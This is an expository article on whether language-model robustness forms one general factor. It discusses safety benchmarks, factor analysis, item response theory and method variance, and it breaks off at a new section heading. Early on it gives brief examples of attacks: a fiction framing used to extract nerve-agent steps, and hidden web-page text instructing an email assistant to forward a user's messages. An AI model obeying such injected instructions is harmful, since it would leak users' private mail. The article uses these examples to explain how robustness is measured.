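# Is there a general robustness factor in language models, or many separate ones?

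## What a general robustness factor would be

A language model is robust, in the broad sense, if it keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are reworded, corrupted, shifted or hostile. Researchers measure robustness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Because there are so many benchmarks, people who choose between models or regulate them would prefer a single score. The practical question is whether one robustness or safety score can stand in for the others.

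Several organisations already publish such a number. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ranks models on a Risk Index. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages six tests, including one of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse) and one of overconfidence. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, grades whole companies. None of the nine companies in its summer 2026 index got better than a C+. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the grade combines technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. Other organisations report separate scores. In Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, 40% of models score above 80 on a test with 31 jailbreak methods, but only four models score above 80 on a separate test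 of honesty.

Whether an average of robustness scores can replace the individual scores depends on whether they rise and fall together across models, and on why they do. They might do so because a single unobserved trait causes them all, because capable models do better at everything, or because the tests share a format and a judge. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found that weaknesses in how benchmark makers pick phenomena, tasks and metrics undermine the resulting claims. It gave "safety" and "robustness" as examples of abstract things that are hard to measure.

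### Four things the word covers

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) formally defines robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays stable or correct when the input is perturbed or comes from a different distribution than the training data. But a model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase is perfectly stable, and one that refuses every request withstands every jailbreak. So a robustness test has to specify both a disturbance and the behaviour that should survive it, and the familiar senses of "robustness" differ in both.

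The mildest disturbances are rewordings and typos. A model that answers 366 to "How many days are there in a leap year?" should also answer 366 to "how mnay days does a leap year have". But Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted benchmark performance.

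Distribution shift means that the inputs in use differ systematically from those in training. Language is a good example. *LSR* (2026) compares refusals of matched harmful prompts in English and in four West African languages, and the refusal rate falls from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the others. (The behaviour under test here is refusal, so this is a safety test and a distribution-shift test at once. The senses overlap, which is part of the trouble.)

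In a jailbreak, the user creates the disturbance deliberately. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the user might ask for a scene in a novel where a chemist talks through the steps, and a robust model would refuse that request too.

Resistance to injected instructions depends on recognising where text came from, which a typo test doesn't test. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their email to summarise a web page, and the page contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the user's last ten messages. The assistant should summarise the page without forwarding anything, even though the same instruction would have been legitimate if the user had typed it.

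Kumar and Mishra conclude that robustness is a collection of related capabilities rather than a single property, and that progress on one may help or harm another. This is a reasonable way to organize the literature, but it takes data to show whether models that are strong in one of these capabilities tend to be strong in the others.

### Models by tests

Nearly all the studies start from the same kind of table, in which each row is a language model, each column is a test, and each cell holds a score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) filled one in for 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. The table below is a small example with six models from 2025. Its scores come from HELM, Stanford University's public evaluation suite, as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and its companion page, *Indicator Stanfords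 HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). HarmBench and AIR-Bench consist of harmful or adversarial prompts. XSTest, according to AIMS's *XSTest* page at Stanford, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, so it also measures excessive caution. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last column is the average of HarmBench, XSTest and three other tests.

| Model | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | XSTest | HELM Safety average |
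|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

A rank correlation compares two columns by their order alone, which helps when one test spreads models from 0.40 to 0.98 and another squeezes them between 0.95 and 0.99. Rank the n models on each test, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

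ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

This is Spearman's ρ. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. HarmBench and AIR-Bench order these models the same way except that Llama and Gemini swap places, which gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. Of the 720 ways to order six models, only six agree with the HarmBench order at least this closely, so chance is a poor explanation. HarmBench and XSTest correlate at only about 0.03, after a small correction to the formula because three models tie.

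XSTest's weak correlations don't show that it measures something unrelated. AIMS marks the benchmark as saturated: most models score near the top, and a change of one or two hundredths would reorder them. A test that hardly separates models cannot correlate strongly with anything. Models from one developer and lineage are also not independent observations, which limits what any such table can show. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole model families when they estimate uncertainty. Rank correlations also reflect only differences between models, so if every model lost ten points to typos, no correlation in the table would change.

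The average column ranks the six models in the same order as HarmBench, apart from a tie, because HarmBench is the only one of the five tests with much spread. The ranking by average therefore mostly reflects one test. Grok-4's average of 0.84 also makes it look better than it should, since it scored 0.40 on one of the tests.

### The one-factor model

Suppose a single factor really did run through all the tests. A factor is a statistical dimension estimated from correlations among scores, and the simplest account says that, for each model and each test,

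score = loading × factor + remainder.

Each language model has a single value of the factor, and its score on a test is that value times the test's loading, plus a remainder. The loading measures how strongly the score depends on the factor, and the remainder is everything else that affects the score, including luck. (Kearns writes this for many tests and several factors as x = Lf + e, where the matrix L contains the loadings.) If all scores and the factor are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, because the factor is the only thing they share.

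Suppose two jailbreak tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the general factor, an injection test has a loading of 0.6, and a typo test has a loading of 0.5. Each pair of tests should correlate at the product of its loadings, so the two jailbreak tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The first jailbreak test should correlate at 0.54 with the injection test and 0.45 with the typo test, and the second at 0.48 and 0.40. The injection and typo tests should correlate at 0.30. These correlations can be checked against each other, because there are three ways to split the four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives 0.216 each time. Three tests don't allow such a check, because three loadings can usually be found that fit three positive correlations exactly.

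If the two jailbreak tests instead correlate at 0.85 and the other correlations stay the same, the products no longer match. The two tests then share something beyond the common factor, but we can't tell from the correlations what it is. It could be a trait specific to jailbreaks, or an effect of using the same language model to judge both tests. The second would be an instance of method variance, which the next section discusses along with ways of counting factors. The common factor is also ambiguous, since it might be robustness or it might be general capability.

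A general robustness factor also has to go with better scores on every test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that models which do well on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, a similar set of harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations from −0.77 to −0.67). A single factor can fit this pattern, with positive loadings for the first two tests and a negative one for the third. But models high on that factor refuse more, so it would be better called strictness than robustness.

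### Rival structures

A single general factor is one of four possible structures for robustness. In the second, several factors (one for jailbreaks, say, and one for typos) correlate because each depends partly on a higher-level general factor. In the third, the factors are independent. In the fourth, there is no underlying factor, and "robustness" is the name of a composite that someone has constructed.

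To see what each structure implies, suppose there are two jailbreak tests and two typo tests, and each test loads 0.8 on the factor that directly affects it. In the second structure, suppose the jailbreak and typo factors also each load 0.7 on the general factor.

| Structure | Correlation of the two jailbreak tests | Correlation of a jailbreak test with a typo test |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.64 | 0.64 |
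| Correlated factors with a general one above them | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Independent factors | 0.64 | 0 |
| Composite | any value | any value |

The first three rows match in the middle column, so even a strong correlation among jailbreak tests is no evidence for a general factor. The evidence has to come from the last column, which shows correlations between tests of different kinds. Those are also the correlations that matter in practice. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance in one score that the other accounts for. Under a single general factor, a jailbreak score would account for about 41% of the variance between models on a typo test. Under the second structure, which also has a general factor, it would account for only about 10%, too little to be much help in choosing a model.

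The second structure is also hard to confirm. With only three lower factors, the model has three loadings to explain three correlations, so a general factor will fit almost any three positive correlations. Testing the structure properly takes at least four lower factors, though three can still provide evidence against it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues extracted three factors from eight safety benchmarks. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with a factor for contextual harm and at 0.01 with a factor for truthfulness. A general factor above all three would need a loading of at least 0.65 on refusal strictness to produce the first correlation. Its loading on truthfulness would then have to be below 0.02, which is too low for the factor to count as general.

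A composite score, unlike a factor, doesn't need its components to be correlated. The standard example is the Apgar score, which the anaesthesiologist Virginia Apgar proposed in 1952. It rates a newborn from 0 to 2 on each of heart rate, respiratory effort, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, and adds up the points. According to *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality*, a total of 7 or more suggests a baby in good to excellent condition. The five signs may well be correlated in practice, but a midwife wants to know about a weak heartbeat whether or not it tends to come with poor colour.

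*A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes reflective from formative models by the direction of causation. In a reflective model, the trait causes the scores, so the scores should correlate, and a change in the trait should affect all of them. In a formative model, the parts make up the whole, and their correlations may be positive, negative or zero. Their example is socio-economic status, which a pay rise increases even if the person doesn't move house. Similarly, if a developer improves only a language model's typo handling, a formative robustness composite goes up by definition, but we shouldn't expect the model to resist jailbreaks any better.

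A correlation table can therefore neither refute nor support a composite, so the composite's makers have to defend their choice of parts and weights on other grounds. Avila and colleagues warn that plain averaging lets high and low scores cancel out, as they did for Grok-4. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) also object that the parts of a composite cannot by themselves identify a latent variable, which requires scores that the variable causes. A composite may be a sensible summary of what its makers care about, but it doesn't justify inferring a model's score on a test that nobody ran.

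### Agreement and difference

Two kinds of evidence would justify treating a trait as real and distinct. Psychologists call them convergent validity, which means that tests of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different traits agree less than tests of the same trait do. Desai and colleagues take the pair from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. In Kearns's example, a model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on another, but if mathematics scores correlate just as well with scores on geography trivia, there is no case for a specifically mathematical ability.

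The two requirements apply both to specific kinds of robustness, such as jailbreak resistance, and to general robustness, and these two levels are easy to confuse. If jailbreak tests correlate with typo tests as strongly as with one another, they don't support jailbreak resistance as a separate trait. This result would be expected if robustness were general. But robustness tests must also correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of knowledge and reasoning, because otherwise a single robustness score would just measure capability.

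Failures of convergence are also ambiguous. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks with the same label may disagree because one or both are bad measures, or because their makers meant different and equally legitimate things by the label.

### From tests to single prompts

A benchmark score is already an average over hundreds of prompts, and the question of one trait or many arises inside it as well. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, works at this level. Its table has a column for every prompt, or item, and each cell holds a 1 if the model responded safely and a 0 if it did not. The version that both Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fit to safety benchmarks has two parameters per item:

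P = σ(a(θ − b)).

One example item is a request for a convincing phishing email aimed at hospital staff. P is the probability that a given model refuses it. The model's latent ability, θ (theta), is here its tendency to respond safely, on a scale where 0 is typical and 1 is roughly a standard deviation above. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which refusal and compliance are equally likely, so a high b means that even fairly safe models tend to write the email. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability of refusal rises as θ passes b. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability.

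Suppose the phishing item has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2. A model with θ = 1 refuses with probability 0.5, one with θ = 2 with probability 0.88, and one with θ = 0 with probability 0.12. If a were 0.5, the last two probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, and the item would provide little evidence about which model is safer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark they fitted.

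Weighting items this way can separate models with similar raw scores. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues examined score above 0.95, yet their estimated θ ranges from 1.19 to 6.06. The estimates for models with near-perfect scores warrant some caution because they rest on few failures. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a model scoring 0.957 has given 43 unsafe responses and a model scoring 0.999 has given one.

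θ plays the part that the factor played earlier, and a does the work of the loading. The formula contains only one θ per model. It assumes that a single dimension lies behind every item, and it is the wrong tool for a composite, as *Statistical considerations in a systematic review of proxy measures of clinical behaviour* notes for medical scales. Whether one θ is enough is in dispute even for refusal alone. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a study of 61 model configurations in ten languages, reports that models refuse different types of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) rejects a clean one-factor account of HarmBench.

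## How to tell a trait from a testing method, and how to count factors

Even if one θ accounted for every response on a benchmark, it might not be a trait of the model. A benchmark usually puts all its prompts in one format and scores them by one rule, so a model that suits the format or the judge will do better on every item. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) called every psychological test a "trait-method unit" because its score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. They also proposed a way to separate the two.

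### Crossing traits with methods

Their design uses at least two traits and at least two methods, and measures every trait by every method. For language models, the traits might be jailbreak resistance and robustness to typos. One method might be multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and the other free-text replies graded by an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's responses). That makes four tests, and the multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations among them.

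Campbell and Fiske look for four things in this table. For convergent validity, tests of the same trait by different methods should have correlations large enough to be interesting. The other three requirements concern discriminant validity. These correlations should be higher than those between tests that share neither trait nor method, a basic requirement that published tests often failed. They should also be higher than those between tests of different traits that share a method. Finally, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

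Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between two very similar measurements and validity is agreement between two very different ones. By that standard, the correlation of 0.94 between HarmBench and AIR-Bench in the previous section is closer to reliability, since both tests send harmful requests and grade the replies.

In the studies that Campbell and Fiske collected, method usually mattered more than trait. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. Peer ratings and word-association scores for the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16.

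Another of their examples is closer to the question about robustness. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64, which looks like good evidence for a general attitude to authority. But when the interview measured one attitude and a checklist measured the other, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. Campbell and Fiske saw no evidence of a general attitude in these data. (The two measures of attitude to bosses didn't agree with each other either, so the data are not strong evidence against one.)

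Desai and colleagues offer explanations for why two tests of one concept might disagree. Campbell and Fiske add another, that the trait may not be a single thing. A low correlation fits all of these explanations equally well, though someone who thinks there are many separate kinds of robustness will favour Campbell and Fiske's.

### How a shared method imitates a shared trait

Suppose that every score on the four language-model tests comes from the same formula:

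score = 0.6 × trait + 0.6 × method + noise.

Here "method" means how well the model performs under that way of testing, whichever trait is tested. The traits and methods all have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.28, so each score has variance 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1. Jailbreak resistance and typo robustness correlate at 0.2. The two methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits.

| What two tests share | Calculation | Correlation |
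|---|---|---|
| The trait, but not the method | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| The method, but not the trait | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Neither | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.07 |

A jailbreak test correlates more strongly with a typo test scored by the same judge (0.43) than two tests of jailbreak resistance correlate with each other. Five-sixths of that 0.43 comes from the judge, but a researcher who ran only the judged tests might well conclude that the two kinds of robustness go together.

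With the whole matrix, the researcher can subtract 0.07 from 0.43 to get the method's contribution, 0.36. Campbell and Fiske identified method variance in a matrix of invented correlations the same way, by comparing a correlation of 0.51 within a method with one of 0.22 across methods.

The subtraction measures only the effect of what the two methods don't have in common. If the multiple-choice test and the judged test both consist of short English prompts, a model that is good with short English prompts will do well on all four tests, and every correlation in the table will rise. Campbell and Fiske discuss a case in which verbal and pictorial questions tested people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. The psychologist Philip Vernon attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, a little over 21% to the form of the questions and a little over 11% to their content.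 The general factor might have been technical competence, but all the tests were multiple-choice and used the same kind of answer sheet, so it might equally have been skill or diligence at taking such tests. Campbell and Fiske called the factor "uninterpretable" without methods that differed more and traits that were more independent. A general robustness factor would need to persist when such methods and traits were added.

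### Adding method factors to a model

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which factors each test depends on, and sets all its other loadings to zero. To separate traits from methods, one can give every test a loading on the factor for its trait and another on the factor for its method:

score = trait loading × trait + method loading × method + remainder.

In the worked example, this is easy if we know that the trait loadings are all equal, the method loadings are all equal, and the methods are unrelated. The 0.36 in the table gives the trait loading, 0.07 divided by 0.36 gives the correlation between the traits, and the subtraction gives the method loading. Without those assumptions, we would have to estimate eight loadings and at least one correlation between factors from only six correlations, which is impossible. With three traits and three methods, we would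 have 36 correlations from which to estimate 24 unknowns.

Even then, the full model frequently fails to converge or produces negative variances, including on simulated data that researchers built to suit it (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*). The usual remedies are to assume that the methods are uncorrelated, to leave out one method factor, or to drop the method factors and let the remainders of same-method tests correlate. Experts disagree about which is best, and the choice can affect the answer. Suppose two LLM judges come from the same developer and share its idea of an unsafe reply. A model that assumes uncorrelated methods will attribute this overlap to the traits, making them look more closely related than they are.

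For language models, the larger obstacle is that hardly anyone has measured several traits with each of several methods. Desai and colleagues point out that benchmarks do not vary systematically by method. If all the jailbreak tests use a judge and all the knowledge tests use multiple choice, a statistical model can't be used to determine whether a factor that separates them reflects safety or the use of a judge. Desai and colleagues therefore looked at subsets of benchmarks that tested the same concept in more than one format, and found that sharing an LLM judge predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did.

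It also isn't always clear what should count as method. As Campbell and Fiske put it, one tester's "unwanted response set" may be another tester's trait. A tendency to refuse anything that mentions weapons is a nuisance when testing whether a model recognises harm, but it is the trait of interest in a study of caution. Marsh and colleagues recommend treating traits and methods symmetrically, and deciding whether either is a nuisance based on the purpose of the study.

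### Counting factors

Crossed designs are rare, so most researchers start from whatever scores exist and estimate the number of factors from the correlations, usually using the eigenvalues of the correlation table. If each test's scores are rescaled to have variance 1 and combined in a weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1, the largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance that sum can have. Each later eigenvalue is the greatest variance possible when the weights must also be at right angles to all the earlier sets of weights. With p tests there are p eigenvalues, which add up to p.

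If p tests are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1. If they all correlate at r, the largest is 1 + (p − 1)r. In the worked example, ten kinds of robustness correlate with one another at 0.2. If each is measured with one test, the largest eigenvalue is 4.9, nearly half the total variance, when all ten tests use the same judge, but only 1.6 when each uses a different, unrelated method. A large first eigenvalue is therefore poor evidence for a general trait if the tests share a method.

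Crossing the methods doesn't remove the problem from this kind of analysis. The four tests in the worked example have eigenvalues of 1.86, 1.00, 0.86 and 0.28. The largest belongs to a sum that weights all four tests equally, so it looks general. The second belongs to the contrast between the two methods, and only the third belongs to the contrast between jailbreaks and typos.

The oldest popular rule, Kaiser's, is to count the eigenvalues above 1. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) explains why this is a bad rule: even when the tests are unrelated, chance correlations push about half the eigenvalues in any real sample above 1. With J tests and n test-takers, the eigenvalues of pure noise range roughly from (1 − √(J/n))² to (1 + √(J/n))². The upper end is about 2.7 for 20 unrelated tests and 50 language models, and about 1.15 for the same tests and 4,000 models.

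Parallel analysis, which Horn (1965) proposed in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, compares the real eigenvalues with those of random data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a common version. It shuffles each column of the score table separately, so that each test keeps its scores but they now belong to random models, which destroys the correlations between tests. It then computes the eigenvalues and repeats the process many times. If the largest real eigenvalue is above, say, the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled ones, the first factor is kept. The second-largest real eigenvalue is then compared with the second-largest shuffled ones, and so on until one fails. Kearns applied parallel analysis to 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks and got five factors. The largest eigenvalue was 11.7 out of a possible 19.

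Parallel analysis generally does better than its rivals in simulations, but it needs a lot of test-takers. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) reports a simulation that varied the number of dimensions, the number of items and the amount of missing data. With a sample of 1,000, parallel analysis was right at least 95% of the time in all 36 conditions. With a sample of 250, it was that accurate in 31 conditions, and with a sample of 100 in only 14. Desai and colleagues had 53 models, and the safety study by Spagliardi and colleagues had 77.

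The number of factors can also change with the choice of models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured 19 behavioural traits in altered versions of three language models. Parallel analysis supported three factors for two of the models and four for the other when there were 73 to 89 versions of each, but only one or two factors when there were 14 to 18. The smaller sets also contained only one type of alteration, so sample size may not be the whole explanation. Still, a study that finds one factor in a small set of models might find three in a larger set.

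According to Braeken and van Assen, parallel analysis also misses factors when they correlate strongly and when each has few tests. Both problems are likely to matter for robustness. If the structure from the previous section has two jailbreak tests, two typo tests and a general factor above them, their formulas give eigenvalues of 2.27 and 1.01 for the two factors. But with 50 models and four unrelated tests, the second largest eigenvalue is typically about 1.1 by chance. Parallel analysis would therefore usually report a single factor, even though jailbreak resistance and typo robustness share less than a quarter of their variance.

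Dobriban and Owen describe the other weakness, which they call shadowing. If one factor is very large, shuffling spreads its variance into the noise, which raises the threshold that all the other factors must pass to be counted. Their example of such a factor is overall ability in educational testing, and general capability could be another in language models. To correct for shadowing, they estimate the first factor, subtract it, and look for more factors in what is left.

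The count can also be too high. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) applied several rules to one large set of measurements of software code. Parallel analysis gave 21 factors, Kaiser's rule gave five, and the scree plot, which is read by looking for a bend in the curve of eigenvalues, gave anything from two to seven. The theory behind the measurements predicted six, and the analysis used seven. With a very large sample, the noise threshold is so low that trivial factors can pass it, including what Braeken and van Assen call "bloated specifics", which arise when variables overlap artificially. Two jailbreak benchmarks that reuse the same prompts could produce such a factor.

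These rules also tend to be better at counting principal components, which don't account separately for the noise in each test, than at counting factors. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) makes this point in its survey of the classical rules, and uses held-out data instead to choose the number of factors.

### Fit and prediction

With a definite structure in mind, one can ask how well it reproduces the observed correlations. The raw measure of misfit is χ² (chi-squared), which grows with the sample. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of correlations minus the number of parameters available to fit them. Two indices built from these appear in most factor studies. The root-mean-square error of approximation is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size:

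RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))).

The comparative fit index measures the improvement over a baseline model in which all the tests are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline. (In both formulas, a negative difference counts as zero.) By the conventions Kearns cites, a model is acceptable with an RMSEA of at most 0.10 and a CFI of at least 0.90, and excellent with an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95. The best-fitting of the five-factor models in that thesis has χ² = 1,547 with 86 degrees of freedom and 4,395 language models, which gives an RMSEA of about 0.062. Its CFI is 0.98.

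However, a good fit doesn't rule out other structures. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures using results on individual questions, rather than benchmark totals, from a public leaderboard of more than 4,000 models and six capability benchmarks. The table below gives the median results for five of the structures. In a bifactor model, every question depends directly on a general factor and on a separate factor for its own benchmark. AUC is the chance that a held-out correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a held-out wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

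| Structure | General factor? | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmark factors | No | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | Yes | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| General factor above benchmark factors | Yes | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | No | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | Yes | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Three of the five structures, including one with no general factor, have the same RMSEA. The two indices also conflict, since an RMSEA of 0.05 counts as excellent fit but a CFI of 0.80 isn't acceptable. This can happen because single questions correlate weakly, so a baseline that assumes no correlations isn't very wrong and leaves less room for the improvement that CFI measures. Hardy and colleagues also warn that the conventional cutoffs come from simulations with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 variables, and may not apply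 to a leaderboard.

Held-out prediction is a useful check because a flexible statistical model can fit accidents of the data. But it is a poor test of whether the model captures the correlations between benchmarks. Independent factors get those correlations badly wrong, yet they predict held-out answers almost as well as the bifactor model does, because a language model's other answers on the same benchmark are usually enough to predict the next one. The 0.55 for correlated factors is also hard to interpret as evidence for a general factor. A general factor above benchmark factors is a special case of correlated factors, so if the general-factor model is true, the correlated-factors model is too. The 0.55 is more likely due to overfitting, which Hardy and colleagues meant this test to detect.

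They then randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the models. The flexible models could still fit well, so a good fit for a model with a "jailbreak resistance" factor doesn't show that the jailbreak items belong together. One would have to show that the fit gets worse when other items replace them.

Desai and colleagues use prediction to answer a narrower question, whether two benchmarks need one latent trait or two. They hide 20% of the individual responses, fit one model that gives each language model a single θ for both benchmarks and another that gives it a separate θ for each, and compare how well the two predict the hidden responses. Better predictions from separate traits would suggest that the benchmarks measure different things, except that the single-trait model can't represent a trait that raises scores on one benchmark and lowers them on the other. If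 one strictness factor drove both refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests), the two-trait model would still predict better, even though a single trait would be enough once one benchmark's scores were reversed.

### The same table with and without a general factor

Exploratory factor analysis leaves all the loadings free, so with two or more factors, no amount of data can single out one set of factors. Replacing the factors with mixtures of them and adjusting the loadings to match leaves the predicted correlations exactly the same. This is called rotation because it amounts to turning the axes on a graph while the points stay still.

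Take the four tests with a general factor above jailbreak resistance and typo robustness. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.64 and tests of different kinds at 0.31. All three of these descriptions reproduce those numbers, up to rounding:

| Description | Loadings of each jailbreak test | Loadings of each typo test | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast | 0.69 and 0.40 | 0.69 and −0.40 | 0 |
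| Two unrelated factors | 0.77 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.77 | 0 |
| Two correlated factors | 0.80 and 0 | 0 and 0.80 | 0.49 |

A researcher could report the first row as a general factor on which every test loads at 0.69, or the second as a jailbreak factor and a typo factor, each with a slight effect on the other kind of test. Both rows come from the same data and fit it equally well. Unrotated solutions tend to look like the first row, while the popular rotations, which are designed to give each test one large loading and otherwise small ones, produce something like the other two rows. So a statement such as "the first factor explains 60% of the variance" means little unless it specifies the rotation.

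The number of factors can also depend on the scale of the scores. In Kearns's analysis of raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then corrected the scores for guessing and stretched the scale near its ends, so that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.54. With these scores, the analysis found two factors, which accounted for 41% and 37%. Kearns regards the original dominant factor as largely a stand-in for model size, but including size in the analysis of the transformed scores barely changed the result (41% and 36%), so the change of scale split the factor. Many robustness scores are close to the maximum, where this transformation has the most effect.

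### Factors that come from the choice of models

Suppose that typo robustness and jailbreak resistance are uncorrelated among small models and among large models, but that large models average two within-group standard deviations higher on both tests. If we pool equal numbers of small and large models, the large models average one standard deviation above the overall mean on each test, and the small models average one below it. In these units, the size difference raises the variance of each test from 1 to 2 and the covariance between them from 0 to 1, so the pooled correlation is 0.5.

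If we add more tests that behave in the same way, every pair will correlate at 0.5. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.71 then fits perfectly, and with enough language models it will pass parallel analysis, RMSEA and CFI. The factor is real and predicts scores, but it is just model size. Someone choosing between two large models would learn nothing about their resistance to jailbreaks from their typo scores.

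The obvious remedy is to remove the effect of size first. When Kearns did this for the reasoning tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the agreement but not most of it. However, if larger models are more robust because they have more of some general robustness trait, this correction also removes part of that trait. Splitting the panel of models by date is cruder but easier to interpret. Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses separately for models from before and after October 2024 and got similar results in both groups, which is some evidence that the results don't just reflect differences between old and new models.

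Kearns doubts that there is a stable population of language models to sample from. Developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the available models change quickly. A correlation found among one year's releases might therefore not hold for the next year's, even if the sample was large.

Selection can hide a correlation as well as create one. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of test-takers lowers correlations, and that it is more serious when the range is narrower on some traits than on others. Comparing a saturated test such as XSTest with an unsaturated one such as HarmBench raises this problem. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.34. Desai and colleagues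 dropped four benchmarks because the gap between the best model and the median one was too small.

Finally, a results table usually has fewer independent models than rows. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, and note that it makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest families. Suppose 50 models come from ten families of five, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8 on each of two unrelated tests. The correlation between the tests will then vary by chance as much as it would with 14 independent models. Chance could easily produce correlations up to about 0.5 in either direction, compared with about 0.3 for 50 independent models. Correlations from small sets of models are unreliable for the same reason, and one between agent-safety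 tests disappeared when more models were added.

Desai and colleagues resample by family, using a cluster bootstrap. They draw 31 families at random with replacement, the same number as in their panel, and recompute the correlation on all the models in those families, counting a family's models twice if it is drawn twice. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Because they draw whole families, the interval reflects the number of families as well as the number of models. Resampling doesn't change the estimate, though. If one developer contributes a quarter of the models, its models still have a quarter of the weight in the correlation, and if it trains for typo robustness and jailbreak resistance together, the two may look like one trait.

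## The general capability factor and how far safety scores follow it

If robustness scores rise and fall together, general capability is an obvious possible explanation. Large models trained on a lot of text do better than small ones on almost every test of knowledge and reasoning, and they may do better on robustness tests too. How much capability could explain depends on whether it is itself a single factor and on how closely safety scores follow it.

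### One capability factor or several

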